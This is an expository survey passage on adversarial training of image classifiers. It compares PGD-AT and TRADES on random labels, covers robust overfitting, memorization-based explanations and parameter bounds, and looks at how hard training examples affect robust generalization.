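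If the loss were strongly concave in the image, with a single, suitably curved peak within the budget, the worst-case image would move gradually as the weights changed, and the jumps would disappear. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) points out that this condition does not hold in practice and includes the extra term in its bounds on the error on new data. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) and *PRBench* (2025) also discuss this term in connection with robust overfitting. Whether training converges is a separate question.

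### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives an upper bound, so a network's gradient can jump by at most $2\epsilon K$ but may change far less. Dong and colleagues show that the bound is tight, which means only that some cases reach it.

The theorem also doesn't explain why PGD-AT fails to converge with random labels, because it holds equally for true labels, with which PGD-AT converges at the same budget. $K$ could be larger with random labels, but the theorem doesn't imply that it is. A similar bound holds for TRADES, with an extra term of $2\beta\epsilon K'$, where $K'$ is a constant from a different assumption. Since nobody knows how $K$ and $K'$ compare, the two bounds can't show which method has the more stable gradient.

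The evidence for instability therefore comes from measurements. Dong and colleagues shifted a network's initial weights slightly in a random direction, attacked the images again and measured how much the gradient changed. The gradient changed abruptly for PGD-AT, even after small shifts, but more gradually for TRADES and for the clean loss alone. The direction of the gradient showed the same contrast. Part of the abrupt change may be due to the attack's random start, since two attacks on the same weights can end at different perturbations.

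Gradients for the same data in successive epochs also agreed less in direction under PGD-AT than under TRADES. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence, because the PGD-AT run was failing while the TRADES run was succeeding, and the failure could have caused part of the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the perturbations change abruptly when the weights change. They shifted the weights of trained networks by equal amounts in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found for the two versions. The perturbations were nearly the same when the direction was random, but differed greatly when it was the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. So in a trained network, how far the worst-case image moves seems to depend heavily on the direction of the weight change. This result supports the mechanism, but the networks had learned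 true labels, so it doesn't show that the mechanism stops PGD-AT from fitting random labels.

### How TRADES gets past the start

In roughly the first 25 epochs of TRADES training on random labels, accuracy on the clean training images began to rise but robust training accuracy did not. TRADES first fits the clean images much as ordinary training would, and later extends the fit to the box of allowed perturbations around each one.

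Early in training, the gradient of the KL term is much smaller than that of the clean loss, so the clean loss determines most of each update. Later the KL term has the larger gradient, and the network learns to keep its predictions unchanged under attack.

An untrained network gives similar probabilities for all images, so a perturbation can't change them much. The KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, whereas the cross-entropy grows in proportion to it. Suppose there are two classes and a perturbation lowers the probability of the labelled class from 0.50 to 0.45. The cross-entropy rises by about 0.11, from 0.69 to 0.80, but the KL divergence is only 0.005, or 0.03 after multiplying by β = 6.

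Dong and colleagues split the PGD-AT loss into the clean loss and the additional loss that the attack causes. They divided the size of the second part's gradient by that of the first, and did the same for the two terms of TRADES. The ratio was consistently higher for PGD-AT over the first 1,000 updates, so the attack has a substantial effect on PGD-AT from the beginning, before the network has fitted any labels.

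### Adding a clean loss to PGD-AT

If PGD-AT fails because it lacks this first stage, then adding one should help. Dong and colleagues tested this by training on a mixture of the two losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\gamma\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\Big\}.$$

They raised γ gradually from 0 to 1, so training began with the clean loss alone and ended with exactly the PGD-AT loss. This time the network fitted the random labels.

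This is better evidence than the theorem or the gradient measurements because it shows what happens when the supposed cause is changed. Gradient descent can reach a low PGD-AT loss on random labels if it starts from weights that already fit the clean images, but not if it starts from random weights.

The experiment doesn't prove that unstable gradients are the obstacle, and Liu and colleagues describe a somewhat different one. In their CIFAR-10 runs with true labels, larger budgets led to smaller gradients during the first 2,000 updates. The weights stayed closer to their starting point and the training error fell more slowly, as if the network were stuck on a plateau.

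Random labels could make such a plateau much harder to leave. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30 on every image, and no attack can raise it. Once the network starts responding to details of the images, the attack can use those responses to push the loss above 2.30. With true labels, learning a shared pattern may lower the loss by more than the attack raises it, but with random labels there is no such pattern to learn. Starting with the clean loss would help in either case, since it removes both the jumps and the penalty for early, fragile responses.

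Liu and colleagues' remedy was to increase the budget gradually from zero. With a ResNet-18 and true labels, a linear increase reduced robust test error at the end of training from 55.0% to 53.5%. Trying the same schedule on random labels while recording the size and stability of the gradients might help separate the two explanations.

### Failures when some or all labels are correct

PGD-AT also fails when 80% of the labels are random. To find out why, Dong and colleagues compared 100 correctly labelled training images with 100 wrongly labelled ones. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at the beginning, which helped the network learn the classes. In PGD-AT, the two groups' gradients were almost the same size. Dong and colleagues conclude that unstable gradients from the wrong labels overwhelm the useful ones from the correct labels.

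This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a gradient's size doesn't indicate its direction. Gradients from random labels should partly cancel when averaged over a batch, while gradients from correct labels should reinforce each other. The explanation works only if the noise left after averaging is still large enough to hide the useful signal, which we can't determine from the measured sizes.

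At a perturbation budget of 64/255, PGD-AT fails even when every label is correct, while TRADES reaches a training accuracy of about 50%. This failure does not show that PGD-AT prevents memorization.

### Why the failure is no evidence of resistance to memorization

The mixed-loss experiment shows that a network can fit random labels under the PGD-AT loss once it is past the start of training, so the random-label experiment does not establish that PGD-AT memorizes less than TRADES. When most labels are correct, PGD-AT can fit the incorrect ones without a mixed loss. Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 fitted shuffled labels on a tenth of the training set, even though it is much smaller than the Wide ResNets that failed on fully random labels. The correct labels on the other images probably got training past its difficult early stage, after which the network could memorize the shuffled ones.

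The same caution applies to *How benign is benign overfitting?*, where training accuracy drops at larger budgets. Larger budgets also make optimization harder, so with a different schedule the network might have memorized some of the images it failed to fit.

There is also direct evidence that PGD-AT memorizes true labels. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) estimated Feldman's score for 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images. The scores were generally higher under PGD-AT than under ordinary training, and the adversarially trained networks memorized many images that ordinary networks had not.

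TRADES can fit random labels from scratch and PGD-AT can't, but PGD-AT shows more robust overfitting on the true labels. In Dong and colleagues' runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three repetitions, robust test accuracy fell between the best and final checkpoints by 7.7 points with PGD-AT and 2.8 points with TRADES.

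## How a network can be robust around its training images and not around new ones

After long adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classifies nearly all attacked training images, about 86% of unattacked new images, and only about half of attacked new images. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain how these three results can occur together. They construct a classifier that combines them and show that it needs far fewer parameters than a truly robust classifier may need. They also prove that adversarial training leads a small network to a similar state on artificial data.

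### An ordinary classifier with stored exceptions

With two classes labelled −1 and +1, a classifier can return a single number whose sign gives the class. Li and Li start from an ordinary classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ that is right on almost all clean images but can be fooled by an attack on a substantial share of them. They keep its output everywhere except within the perturbation budget δ of a training image, where they substitute that image's label:

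$$f_{\mathcal S}(X)=f_{\text{clean}}(X)\Big(1-\mathbb I\big\{X\in\textstyle\bigcup_{i}\mathbb B(X_i,\delta)\big\}\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,\mathbb I\big\{X\in\mathbb B(X_i,\delta)\big\}.$$

The ball $\mathbb B(X_i,\delta)$ contains every input an attacker can reach from the training image $X_i$. If the budget limits the change to each colour value, the ball is a box. The indicator $\mathbb I$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

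Suppose each image is a single number, and the ten possible images are 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 36, labeled "cat" and "dog" alternately. The attacker may shift an image by up to 1. The clean classifier switches class at 0.5, 4.5, 8.5 and so on, half a unit above each image. It classifies all ten images correctly, but adding 1 to any of them changes the prediction.

Suppose the training set is 4, 8, 20 and 32. The stored exceptions set the output to "dog" from 3 to 5, "cat" from 7 to 9, "dog" from 19 to 21 and "cat" from 31 to 33. The boundary next to each of these four images moves from 0.5 to 1 unit away, just out of the attacker's reach, but the boundary next to the other six stays where it was.

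| Classifier | Clean error, all ten images | Robust error, four training images | Robust error, six new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean classifier | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean classifier with stored exceptions | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Boundaries halfway between images | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one dimension, a classifier can be robust everywhere without having more boundaries than the clean classifier, as the last row shows.

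The construction works in any number of dimensions if images of different classes are always more than 2δ apart. An image inside a ball then has the same label as the training image at the centre, so the exceptions never add a clean error. The label is right throughout each ball, so robust training error is zero. Li and Li overlook that the balls of two training images from the same class may overlap, but the labels there add up to +2 or −2, so the sign is still right.

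If a new image is more than 2δ away from every training image, an attack on it works exactly as it did against the clean classifier, because the classifier hasn't changed anywhere within the attacker's reach. Robust test error is therefore at least the clean classifier's robust error minus the probability that a new image lies within 2δ of a training image. Li and Li don't estimate this probability. If there were enough training images for the balls around them to cover everywhere that images occur, the same formula would give a truly robust classifier.

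### What the exceptions cost

Li and Li count the parameters that a ReLU network needs to approximate this classifier. A ReLU unit returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the size of some clean classifier grows only polynomially with the number of input values $D$, then $\text{poly}(D)+\tilde O(ND)$ parameters are enough for the version with exceptions, where $N$ is the number of training images and $\tilde O$ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

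The proof builds a small detector for each training image. The squared distance between an input and that image is a sum of $D$ squares, and a few ReLU units can approximate each square closely, so computing the distance takes roughly $D$ parameters. Two more units turn the distance into a soft indicator, which is 1 up to the radius δ and falls to 0 just beyond it. A small multiplication network multiplies the indicator by $y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(X)$, the correction that changes the clean classifier's output to the image's label. The full network adds the $N$ resulting terms to the clean classifier's output.

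For CIFAR-10, $ND$ is the number of colour values in the training set, 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. WRN-28-10, the network that fitted random labels under attack, has about 36.5 million parameters by a layer-by-layer count, less than a quarter of $ND$. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of parameters, not a necessary one.

The omitted constant matters too. For a box, a detector can use two ReLU units per colour value, one that is positive when the value is too high and one when it is too low. Each unit has an input weight, a bias and an output weight, which makes six parameters per colour value and about 920 million for CIFAR-10, or 25 times the size of WRN-28-10. The bound is useful for showing that doubling the number of images roughly doubles the number of parameters needed, but not for judging whether a particular network is large enough.

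A trained network can work with fewer parameters because it only has to tell 50,000 images apart, even after an attack alters them, and attach a label to each. It doesn't have to store whole images. Random labels for all 50,000 amount to about 166,000 bits, whereas 36.5 million 32-bit weights hold more than a billion bits.

### Why robustness on all images may cost far more

Li and Li also prove that, for some data distributions, any ReLU network that is robust on new images needs a number of parameters exponential in $D$. Their proof extends a result from *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) and uses a set of points chosen to be difficult.

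A flat stretch of the clean classifier's boundary in $D$ dimensions has room for exponentially many points spaced 2δ apart. Suppose each point is shifted slightly off the boundary, to one side for class +1 and to the other for class −1, with the sides chosen in any pattern. The flat boundary still separates the classes perfectly, so clean classification is easy. But an attacker can push every point back onto the boundary, removing the shift that distinguished its class. A robust classifier must therefore get the class from the point's position along the boundary, which requires it to encode the whole pattern.

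If networks of a given size could do this for every pattern, they could produce nearly every possible labelling of exponentially many points. The VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, limits how many points they can label like this. For ReLU networks it grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the networks must be exponentially large.

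In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the tiny shift is a non-robust feature, and the only robust information is an arbitrary list, so learning it amounts to fitting random labels. Network size isn't the only obstacle. The training images contain no information about the pattern at other points, so even an unlimited network would fail on new points unless it had seen exponentially many. Attacked photographs of birds, by contrast, still share shapes that identify them as birds. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that moderate size is enough, but it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 requires an exponentially large network.

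Li, Jin and colleagues also give a more favourable result for data that lie on a curved surface with only $k$ dimensions, where a network of size $\exp(O(k))$ can achieve low robust test error. If $k$ were 20 and the constant in the exponent were 1, that would be about 485 million parameters, but a constant of 2 would raise it to more than $10^{17}$. We can't say whether existing networks are too small without knowing $k$ and the constant for real images.

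Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to show that ordinary networks are large enough to be robust. They trained a Wide ResNet with access to the CIFAR-10 test images and reached 99.99% accuracy under attack. This shows that a network of practical size can be robust on nearly all of these images at once. But the network may have memorized the test images, as other networks memorize training images, so the result doesn't show that it would be robust on images it wasn't trained on.

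### How far apart the images are

The construction requires images with different labels to be more than 2δ apart. Otherwise, an attacker can reach the same input from both images, and no classifier can give that input both labels. With true labels, only images of different classes need this gap. If labels are instead drawn at random from ten classes, about nine out of ten pairs of images need it, which can include two photographs of the same frog.

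Yang and colleagues measured these distances from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The distance is the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Gap required (twice the budget) | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Average distance, true labels | Average distance, random labels |
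|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

The true-label distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair with different random labels is twice as far apart as the usual budget requires, which explains why a perfect robust fit is possible there. On SVHN, the closest such pair is too close, so no network could have fitted every random label under attack. This may explain part of the shortfall Dong and colleagues saw on SVHN, though the smallest distance isn't enough to determine how many pairs are affected.

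The distances also help explain failures at larger budgets. At 64/255, two images need a gap of 0.502 to keep their boxes from overlapping, but the average CIFAR-10 image is only 0.479 from its nearest neighbour in another class. This overlap may be the main reason both training methods did so badly at that budget, even with correct labels. At 32/255 the required gap is 0.251. Some pairs are still too close, but most images have plenty of room, so overlap is unlikely to explain why neither method came near 100% there.

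A new image can look the same as a training image and still lie outside the box around it, because the two can differ a lot in one colour value, for instance where an edge has moved by a pixel. CIFAR-10 contains many near-duplicates. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 286 test images, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), using a looser criterion, counted about 800. Most classifiers label 99% to 100% of those 800 correctly.

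When Yang and colleagues gave all images random labels, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label was 0.098. Nine out of ten pairs had different labels, so hardly any pairs can be closer than that. Almost every test image is therefore more than 0.062 from every training image, and the attacker's box around it doesn't touch any stored box. This means that on CIFAR-10, Li and Li's exceptions would protect practically no test image, not even a near-duplicate.

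A gap between classes also means that a robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class is robust to perturbations of size $r$. But building this classifier requires knowing all the images that each class could contain, not just 50,000 examples. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), estimates of the lowest possible robust error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also below the errors that the best defences achieved.

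However, the gap between classes is a poor guide to how large the perturbations used in training should be. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) trained networks with perturbations of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy was highest when the perturbations were less than a fifth of the size that class separation would allow.

### Bounds for robust memorization alone

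Other research studies how large a network must be to fit any $N$ training points robustly, without considering new images. For ordinary memorization, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough, which is 224 for 50,000 images. These parameters must be extremely precise, because the network stores many labels in the digits of each one. Storing 166,000 bits of random labels in 224 numbers would take more than 700 bits per number. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) extends this work on ordinary memorization by describing how width can be exchanged for depth.

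 In one of the constructions in the 2026 paper, the square of the width times the depth is proportional to $N$.

Robust memorization can need more parameters than ordinary memorization, depending on how large the perturbations are relative to the distance between differently labelled points. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) measures this relative size with a ratio ρ, the perturbation budget divided by half the smallest such distance. At ρ = 1, the perturbation balls around the closest pair of differently labelled points touch. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, the distances Yang and colleagues report give a ρ of about 0.3 with true labels and 0.5 with random ones.

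When ρ is below $1/(5N\sqrt D)$, robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization, apart from constants and logarithms. Between that threshold and $1/(5\sqrt D)$, about $ND^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ parameters are enough, and above $1/(5\sqrt D)$, about $ND^2\rho^4$ are enough. For CIFAR-10, the two thresholds are roughly $7\times10^{-8}$ and 0.0036, so ρ for both true and random labels is well within the range that needs the most parameters.

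Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

$$P=\Omega\left(\big(\rho^2\min\{N,D\}+1\big)D+\min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt D\Big\}\sqrt N\right).$$

The first term comes from a dataset that forces the first layer to have at least $\rho^2\min\{N-1,D\}$ units, each connected to all $D$ inputs. The second comes from the VC dimension. With $\rho = 0.3$ and all constants set to 1, the lower bound for a dataset of CIFAR-10's size is about 0.85 million parameters and the upper bound is about 3.8 billion. WRN-28-10 lies between them, so we can't tell from these bounds whether it is large enough.

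These figures are only illustrative. The formulas use Euclidean distance, not the largest change in a colour value, and constants can matter a great deal. For example, at ρ = 0.0036, where two of the upper bounds meet, one formula gives about 22,000 parameters and the other 80. Kim and colleagues also count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros, while Li and Li's detectors leave most connections out, so $ND^2\rho^4$ can be far larger than $ND$ without contradicting it. Kim and colleagues note that the bounds become tight when there are at least about as many input values as images, but CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many images as input values.

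*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) proves that a width proportional to the logarithm of $N$ is necessary and sufficient to keep the protected radius from shrinking as the dataset grows. According to Kim and colleagues, the sufficiency result holds only for ρ up to $1/\sqrt D$, about 0.018 for CIFAR-10. *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) proves that computing a robustly memorizing network of certain simple forms is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find such a network even when one exists.

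### How training can lead to memorization

Li and Li study training itself using artificial images made of patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed direction $w^*$ multiplied by a strength α and by the label (+1 or −1). The other patches contain random noise unrelated to the label. The attacker can change only the signal patch, reducing the signal's strength from α to α − δ, and the budget is large enough to remove nearly all of the signal.

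The network has two layers, and training changes only the first. In the case that Li and Li work out in full, it raises each unit's response to a patch to the third power and adds up the results. Apart from a constant factor, the output multiplied by the correct label is

$$\alpha^3\,\mathcal U+\mathcal V\ \text{ without an attack, and }\ (\alpha-\delta)^3\,\mathcal U+\mathcal V\ \text{ under attack.}$$

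$\mathcal U$ measures how strongly the weights respond to the signal direction, and $\mathcal V$ measures how strongly they respond to the noise in this particular image. The prediction is correct if the total is positive.

Li and Li prove that training passes through three stages:

1. The response to the signal grows quickly, because every training image contains the same signal and their gradients add up. The network soon classifies clean images correctly.
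2. The growth of the signal response nearly stops. Clean images now have a low loss and contribute little to the gradient. Attacked images still have a high loss, but so little of their signal is left that they hardly strengthen the response to it.
3. The response to the noise grows until the network classifies every attacked training image correctly. This takes longer, since each image has its own noise and makes up only a fraction $1/N$ of the average loss.

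For example, let α = 10, δ = 9 and $\mathcal U$ = 0.005. The signal contributes 5 to the output without an attack but only 0.005 under attack. If the network has memorized a training image's noise, so that $\mathcal V$ = 3, the attacked total is 3.005 and the prediction is correct. On a new image, the noise might contribute +0.1 or −0.1. The clean prediction is correct either way, but the attacked prediction depends on the sign of the noise and is wrong half the time. The theorem shows that, in general, clean test error and robust training error approach zero, while robust test error is at least about one half.

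Li and Li's estimates of the stage lengths imply that memorizing the noise takes longer than learning the signal by a factor of about $N$ times the cube of the signal-to-noise ratio. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' observation that networks learned shared patterns before they fitted random labels.

The model makes memorization easier than it is in photographs, because the attacker can't change the noise that identifies each training image. An attack on CIFAR-10 can change every colour value, so a network can only use details of an image that survive the attack. The proof also requires some weight on the clean loss, which excludes pure PGD-AT. It describes only the end of training, so it explains a gap in robustness between training and test images but not why robust test accuracy first rises and then falls.

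Li and Li ran the model with 20 training images. The network reached 100% accuracy on them with and without an attack, 98.5% on clean test images and 17.5% on attacked test images. But they set both α and δ to 10, so the attacker could remove the signal completely. No classifier could then exceed 50% robust accuracy on new images, so the 17.5% isn't evidence that the network missed a robust solution.

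### Comparison with networks trained on photographs

Li and Li also trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT.

| Width factor | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.56% | 64.19% | 43.39% |
| 2 | 84.92% | 79.82% | 43.74% |
| 5 | 85.83% | 97.37% | 46.25% |
| 10 | 86.05% | 99.57% | 50.08% |

Robust training accuracy rises by 35 points from the narrowest network to the widest, while robust test accuracy rises by fewer than 7. Extra parameters evidently help far more with fitting the training images than with robustness on new ones, as the theory suggests. But the same pattern would appear if the training set were too small for a network of any size to learn robust features from it.

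When trained adversarially on MNIST, the three smallest networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. Li and Li connect this with the higher complexity of robust classification. It could also be a failure of optimization, since Liu and colleagues saw networks get stuck at a constant output too.

A more specific test is to look for the edges of the stored boxes. Li and Li measured how steeply the loss can change within various distances of the training images. In networks trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the loss was fairly flat within that distance and much steeper beyond it. Stored boxes would produce this edge, but a truly robust network might have it too, since training doesn't reward robustness beyond that distance. The change during training is more informative. The loss became flatter around training images and steeper around test images.

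Li and Li also prove that the robust gap is at most the average steepness of the loss around all images, multiplied by $N^{-1/(D+2)}$ and an unknown constant. For CIFAR-10 this power of $N$ is 0.996, and halving it would take about $2^{3074}$ times as many images. The theorem therefore links steepness to the gap but gives almost no indication of how much more data would help.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues show that adversarially trained networks do much more than store their training images as exceptions. Their ordinary network classified 93.8% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none under a strong attack. Storing the training images as exceptions would leave both figures practically unchanged. Adversarial training with PGD-AT instead gave 83.5% clean accuracy and 42.1% robust accuracy. It also reduced an estimate of how sharply the output can change near test images from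 426 to 26, and TRADES reduced it to 13. Both methods therefore made the network considerably more stable around images it had never seen, which stored exceptions could not have done.

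## Which examples are fitted late in training, and whether the fit carries over

Adversarial training makes a network more stable around images it has never seen, so at least part of what it learns must carry over. But what it learns from some training images may not. To test this, researchers have ranked the training images by how hard they are to fit and tracked the easy and hard ones separately.

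Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a later paper than the one on the loss landscape, based their ranking on the loss under attack. Let $\bar{\mathcal L}(x)$ be the loss on the attacked version of image $x$, averaged over all epochs. The difficulty score is

$$d(x)=\Pr\big[\bar{\mathcal L}(x)<\bar{\mathcal L}(\tilde x)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr\big[\bar{\mathcal L}(x)=\bar{\mathcal L}(\tilde x)\big],$$

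where $\tilde x$ is a training image picked at random. The score is the share of training images that are harder to fit than $x$, with ties counting half, so the hardest images score close to 0 and the easiest close to 1. If an image has a higher average loss than 48,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it scores about 0.04. The easiest images of a class look much alike. The hardest are far more varied, and some are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

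The ranking changed little with the network or the length of training. When Liu and colleagues switched between a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer Wide ResNet, or between 100 and 200 epochs, an image's score changed by less than 0.04 on average, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about a third. The type of attack mattered more. Scores based on clean images differed from scores based on PGD attacks by 0.17, so an image can be hard to fit under attack without being hard otherwise. Repeated PGD runs of the same ResNet-18 differed by 0.086, which is puzzling because the two architectures differed by less. The comparison of architectures may have used clean images.

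### Easy images first, hard images late

Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by score, trained a ResNet-18 on the whole set with PGD-AT and plotted the average loss of four of the groups. The easiest group's loss fell quickly at the start. Late in training, loss fell much faster for the hardest and fourth-hardest groups than for the easier ones, and robust test error rose over the same period. The order was the same when they trained for 600 epochs.

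They also measured activation size in the last layer before the output, which earlier work had linked to robust features. The activations were large for the easiest images early in training, and the hard images caught up only late. This could mean that the network eventually finds robust features in hard images too, but activations on training images can't show whether those features would survive an attack on new images.

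Part of this result follows from the definition of the score. The score is an average over training, so an image counts as hard if its loss stays high for a long time. If the network eventually fits such an image, the loss has to fall late. The definition does not imply that robust test error should rise at the same time.

Lee and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) observed the same timing in a WRN-28-10. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change. Both changes were smaller at smaller budgets, and in ordinary training, test accuracy fell only marginally. The drop in the learning rate could have caused each change independently, so the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. In the journal version of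 the earlier study, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless conclude that fitting the hard images causes the fall in robust test accuracy.

Lee and colleagues use a linear classifier with two classes to explain why an attack makes hard images harder but barely affects easy ones. For an image at distance $d$ from the boundary on the correct side, the pull on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{d})$, and an attack reduces $d$ by ε. With ε = 1, the pull of a hard image at distance 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.50, while that of an easy image at distance 5 rises only from 0.007 to 0.018. Similarly, in trained networks, they found that the average prediction error on hard images grew considerably with the attack budget but remained small on easy images.

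### Training on the hardest images alone

If a network can learn something general from hard images, it should be able to learn from them alone. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000, with 1,000 from each class, and tested them on the full test set. With PGD-AT, robust test accuracy fell late in training, as usual, for the random images but not for the easiest. Training failed on the hardest images. Changing the learning rate or the optimizer sometimes improved the fit to the training images, but robust test accuracy never rose significantly above the 10% expected from guessing. Networks trained on the same subsets reached reasonable test accuracy with ordinary training and with training against a one-step attack.

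Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a WRN-28-10 and several budgets. They measured robust accuracy with A³, a strong automatic attack.

| Training budget | Easiest 10,000, clean test accuracy | Easiest 10,000, robust test accuracy | Hardest 10,000, clean test accuracy | Hardest 10,000, robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
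| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

In ordinary training, the hardest images are almost as useful as the easiest, so they must contain plenty of information about the classes. Adversarial training loses most of that information as the perturbation budget grows, which suggests that the information is mainly in non-robust features.

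As with the networks trained on random labels, robust accuracy can fall below chance because the attack overturns correct answers. Here the attack overturned 56% of correct answers, compared with 36% for the network trained on the easiest images. Most of the loss of accuracy occurs even without an attack on the test images. Clean accuracy is 19.92%, down from 77.60% with ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues did not balance their subsets by class, so the hardest images in this experiment come mostly from a few classes. Birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs are harder than horses and vehicles. This imbalance alone could have lowered test accuracy, but it can't be the main reason for the failure, because Liu and colleagues' balanced subsets failed too.

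Liu and colleagues tested whether a network that can't learn from hard images alone still benefits from them alongside easier ones. They started with the easiest images and gradually added harder ones. As the training set grew, the best checkpoint kept improving on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the final checkpoint did not always improve. Hard images can therefore help if training stops early enough. It's less clear how hard the helpful images are, because much of the gain could come from images of medium difficulty.

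Networks trained on hard images also appear to change their outputs more sharply. For networks trained at a budget of 8/255, Liu and colleagues computed an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the image. The limit was about 145,000 for networks trained on the easiest images, 936,000 for random images and 5.7 million for the hardest. The hardest-to-easiest ratio was 39, compared with 12 at 2/255. These figures are weak evidence, because such limits are very loose and some networks trained on random labels have looked simpler than networks trained on true labels when measured with similar limits.

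There is a theoretical argument as well. Liu and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on artificial images that consist of a signal and random noise. The signal has a fixed direction, its sign gives the class, and its strength $r$ is lower for harder images. Let $g$ be the cosine of the angle between the direction that the classifier learns and the direction of the signal. On new images of strength $r$, the robust error is

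$$\Pr\big[Z>r\,g-\epsilon\big],\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The weaker the signal in the training images, the more the classifier relies on their noise and the smaller $g$ becomes. Suppose $g$ is 0.9 after training on easy images and 0.5 after training on hard ones. For new images with $r=3$, the error rates are 0.3% and 6.7% without an attack, and 4.5% and 30.9% with an attack budget of ε = 1, so the gap widens from about 6 points to 26. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap grows with the budget, but in the formula this can hold only up to a point, because a very large budget pushes both error rates towards 100%.

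### Robust only when trained on

The most direct evidence is the leave-out test by Lee and colleagues, in which a network was robust on the 5,000 hardest images only if it had trained on them. The test probably exaggerates how much training on an image matters, because they chose those images for their difficulty.

The label-shuffling experiment avoids this weakness because it measures accuracy on test images that were not used in the ranking. With random labels on the 5,000 hardest images, final robust test accuracy under A³ was 45.7% for PGD-AT, compared with 46.1% with the correct labels. For TRADES, the figures were 46.2% and 46.7%. Clean test accuracy fell more, by 4.5 points for PGD-AT and 2.7 points for TRADES.

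Lee and colleagues explain these results with a toy model in which an image is a short list of features and the label is +1 or −1. One feature is robust, many are non-robust, and one is a "memorization feature" that only hard images have. The table gives the average product of each feature and the label.

| Feature | Ordinary images | Hard images in the training set | New hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
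| Robust feature | $\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Each non-robust feature | $\beta\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ |
| Memorization feature | 0 | $\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ |

Every non-zero entry also has random noise with variance 1. The attacker can shift each feature by ε, which is larger than $\beta\eta$ but smaller than $\eta$. For example, if $\eta=2$, $\beta=0.25$ and ε = 1, an attack lowers the robust feature from 2 to 1, so it still points to the correct class, but lowers a non-robust feature from 0.5 to −0.5. Adversarial training therefore gives the non-robust features no weight. It weights the other two in proportion to the numbers of ordinary and hard training images, so the ratio is 9 to 1 if there are 45,000 ordinary images and 5,000 hard ones.

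For a hard image, the memorization feature alone then decides the prediction. If the classifier adds no constant to its score, it classifies 84% of the hard training images correctly under attack. On new hard images, it is right 69% of the time without an attack and 31% with one, compared with 50% for guessing. This matches the experiments well. The network is robust on the hard images it trained on, but training on them helps with similar new images only when those images aren't attacked.

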